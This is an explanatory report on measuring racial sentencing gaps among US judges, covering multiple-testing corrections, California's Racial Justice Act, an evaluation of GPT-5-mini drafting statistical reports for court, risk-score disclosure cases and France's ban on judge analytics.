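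One remedy is to divide the 5 percent threshold by 767, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5 percent or less. But this stricter test raises the smallest gap that the analyst can reliably find for a single judge from 22 months to 39. A milder method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged judges. It is better suited to an audit in which someone then reads the flagged judges' files, since a false alarm wastes only some reading time.

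In July 2021, some of JUSTFAIR's creators and a colleague released a paper on the "most discriminatory" federal judges. It accused two judges in Pennsylvania and one in New Jersey of giving Black and Hispanic defendants sentences twice as long as White defendants'. The next month they withdrew all their estimates for individual judges. The lead author, Christian Michael Smith, explained that chance, patterns in the missing data or hidden features of the cases could make an unproblematic judge look extreme, according to *Authors of provocative paper retract judge-specific claims about "most discriminatory" federal sentencing* (2021).

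The blog post *“The most discriminatory federal judges” update* (2021) suggests drawing a small graph for each judge that plots each defendant's actual sentence against the sentence predicted without information about the judge, with one dot per defendant and the dots colored by race. The graph would show whether a judge's gap came from many defendants or a few with very long sentences, but not which cases were missing.

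In the published version of the paper, Goldrosen and colleagues report how much racial gaps vary across judges. That is a safer use of the data, because an analyst can estimate the spread among hundreds of judges much more precisely than any one judge's gap.

Pooling judges also lets an analyst find smaller gaps. With 50 defendants per group for each judge, 32 judges together provide 1,600 per group, enough to reliably find an average gap of 4 months. Pooling is how Cohen and Yang could detect a 3-month difference between Republican and Democratic appointees. An analyst could also pool judges by courthouse or by whether they saw a recommendation. But the result describes the pool, and some of its judges may have no gap. For estimates of individual judges, shrinkage uses data from the whole pool to pull each estimate toward the average.

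Topaz, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *Federal criminal sentencing*, pooled cases by district and found significant unexplained differences between minority and White defendants in 14 districts. With one test at the 5 percent level in each of the 94 federal districts, chance alone would produce about five such results, so it is unlikely to explain all 14. But a district's figure reflects the work of its judges, prosecutors and defense lawyers, any of whom, Topaz and colleagues say, may be treating defendants differently.

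### What a statistical gap is worth in court

Under the US Constitution, even a large and precisely measured gap is rarely enough to overturn a sentence. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a White police officer, relied on a study which found that defendants in the state's murder cases were much more likely to be sentenced to death if their victims were White. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court required proof, beyond statistical studies, that the people who decided his own case had meant to discriminate (Committee on Revision of the Penal Code, *California's Racial Justice Act and Related Matters*, 2025).

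Measurements in this field seldom meet that standard. A racial gap across a court's cases is an average, so it doesn't show whether race affected a particular defendant's sentence.

California rejected this standard for its own courts in the Racial Justice Act of 2020. The act allows claims based on biased language as well as claims based on statistics. GovBuddy's *AB 1071* (2025) reproduces the text as the legislature amended it in October 2025. To challenge a sentence with statistics, a defendant must show that two things are more likely true than not:

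- The sentence was longer or more severe than those of similarly situated people convicted of the same offense.
- Courts in that county more often imposed longer or more severe sentences for that offense on people of the defendant's race than on others.

A similar rule covers charges, and another covers gaps based on the victim's race. The defendant doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

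The act also addresses which case differences to adjust for. A prosecutor can defend a gap by giving race-neutral reasons for it, but those reasons must be free of implicit or systemic bias. People can be similarly situated without being identical. A defendant's past convictions may count as a relevant difference, but the court must consider any defense evidence that biased policing affected those convictions. The act doesn't specify how much weight to give that evidence, so two experts could adjust for criminal record differently and reach opposite conclusions.

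The groups must show a "significant difference", but it doesn't have to be statistically significant. This matters because the county rule makes samples small. In one of Komarla's comparisons of White and Black people, concerning drug crimes, the odds ratio was 0.48, with a 95 percent range from 0.09 to 2.38, so the data were compatible with one group's odds being less than a tenth of the other's or more than twice as high. Requiring statistical significance would leave defendants in small counties with almost no chance of success, but without that requirement a court may mistake luck for bias.

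Defendants have also had trouble getting the data. Some courts rejected their requests for county records because they had only statewide figures, even though they were requesting the county figures. Two justices of the California Supreme Court called this "an impossible catch-22", according to the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code. The 2025 amendments to California's Racial Justice Act allow anyone in a proceeding under the act to request relevant evidence held by the state if they show good cause. The amendments also require a remedy when a court finds a violation, and the legislature stated that statistics can be enough to get a hearing and may be enough to win. *Governor Newsom Signs Major Amendments to California’s Racial Justice Act into Law* (Bonner, 2025) gives January 1, 2026 as the effective date. The sponsor has introduced AB 1958, another bill to amend the same section,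 according to LegiPlex.

A right to request records doesn't help if nobody kept them. By July 2025, the Committee's staff knew of only three statistical claims that trial courts had decided on the merits. In two, the courts rejected the expert's methods and faulted the defense for not giving examples of people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct. In the third, an expert testified that Black people in Contra Costa County were almost 44 percent more likely to face a more serious gang charge, and the court dismissed that charge. The successful claim was about charging, so it is not evidence that courts will accept similar statistics about judges.

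### Drafting the evidence with a language model

Few defendants can afford a statistician. Redo.io, a free platform that Komarla describes, is meant to reduce weeks or months of work to about an hour. A lawyer first picks a comparison group, such as everyone in the prison data who was sentenced in Contra Costa County for robbery with a gun, and can exclude people with certain earlier convictions. The lawyer then chooses two ethnic groups and an outcome.

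Ordinary software does the calculations, because language models make too many mistakes with statistics. It reports the relative risk, which divides one group's rate by the other's, the odds ratio, which divides their odds, and a chi-square test, which checks whether chance could easily explain the difference. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other get a long sentence, the relative risk is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 2.25. Both are correct, but a judge who mistakes the odds ratio for a ratio of rates will think the gap is much larger than it is.

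OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then turns the numbers into a report for the court. Komarla tested 30 such reports. People with university training in statistics scored them from 0 to 1, and GPT-5-mini also scored each report 15 times.

| What the report had to do | Human score | GPT-5-mini's score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute gaps to the system, not to a group's inherent criminality | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Explain the limits of the data | 0.94 | 0.75 |
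| Explain the p-value | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Reconcile the three measures | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Explain what the sample size means for the odds ratio | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Overall | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The model scored lowest on sample size, which matters most in a small county. The prompt told the model to attribute gaps to systemic factors, so its perfect score is less impressive. Rejecting claims about inherent criminality is right, but the numbers aren't enough to establish that the justice system caused the gap.

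Some of the scoring rules are also questionable. The rubric requires a split between the groups no more uneven than 60–40, but an uneven comparison can be very precise if both groups are large. With the same 40-month standard deviation as before, comparing 1,000 people with 9,000 gives a standard error of 1.3 months, while comparing 50 people with 50 gives 8 months.

A sample report in the paper seems to make a more basic mistake. It finds that Hispanic prisoners are more likely than White prisoners to have the sentence type "DSL" and concludes that this puts Hispanic people at a disadvantage. DSL appears to stand for California's determinate sentencing law, under which people serve a fixed term. The database's other types are second-strike, third-strike and life sentences, which are generally harsher. If DSL does have that meaning, the report has the disadvantage backward. None of the scoring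 criteria directly checks for this kind of error.

Komarla says that lawyers must review every report before filing it. The evaluation tested how well the model explained results it was given, not whether the comparison group was fair or whether a court would accept the evidence. A better language model could write clearer reports, but the data would still omit the judge's reasons, the plea offers and everyone who avoided prison.

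### Access to the tools and to judges' names

A defendant may also want to challenge the recommendation itself. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that the use of a COMPAS risk score at his sentencing violated due process because the tool's maker treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't examine how the score was produced. He also objected to the tool's use of gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal, but said judges may not treat the score as decisive and must receive written warnings about the tool's limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

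Under *Loomis*, defendants can dispute the answers that went into their score but not the weights the tool gives those answers. With a public point scale like Virginia's, they can check both. Warren and colleagues recommend that courts disclose in their findings when AI informed a decision and that defense lawyers get full access to the tool and its reasoning.

Virginia's 2025 statute on AI tools is more modest. It covers any machine-based system that analyzes data to produce recommendations or predictions, so it can include simple scoring software. As it stood in the Code of Virginia in June 2026, with no later amendments listed, the statute requires a human to make every sentencing decision. It also makes the use of a recommendation subject to "any challenge or objection permitted by law", which doesn't seem to create new grounds for a challenge. The statute doesn't require courts to record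 the recommendation, test the tool for bias or disclose how it works.

France has restricted the study of judges instead. A 2019 law prohibits reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices. Violators face up to five years in prison. The law protects judges from unreliable rankings like the one the American researchers withdrew, and makes it harder for lawyers to seek out favorable judges. But it also hinders comparisons that could show how much a sentence depends on the judge.

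An audit doesn't need to reveal judges' names, even to the researchers. A court could replace each judge's name with a code that stays the same from case to case. Researchers could then estimate the spread of judge effects and racial gaps, while the court kept the key and reviewed any files the researchers flagged. In a courthouse with only two or three judges, hearing dates or types of case could still reveal who they are, so the court would also have to limit access to the data.
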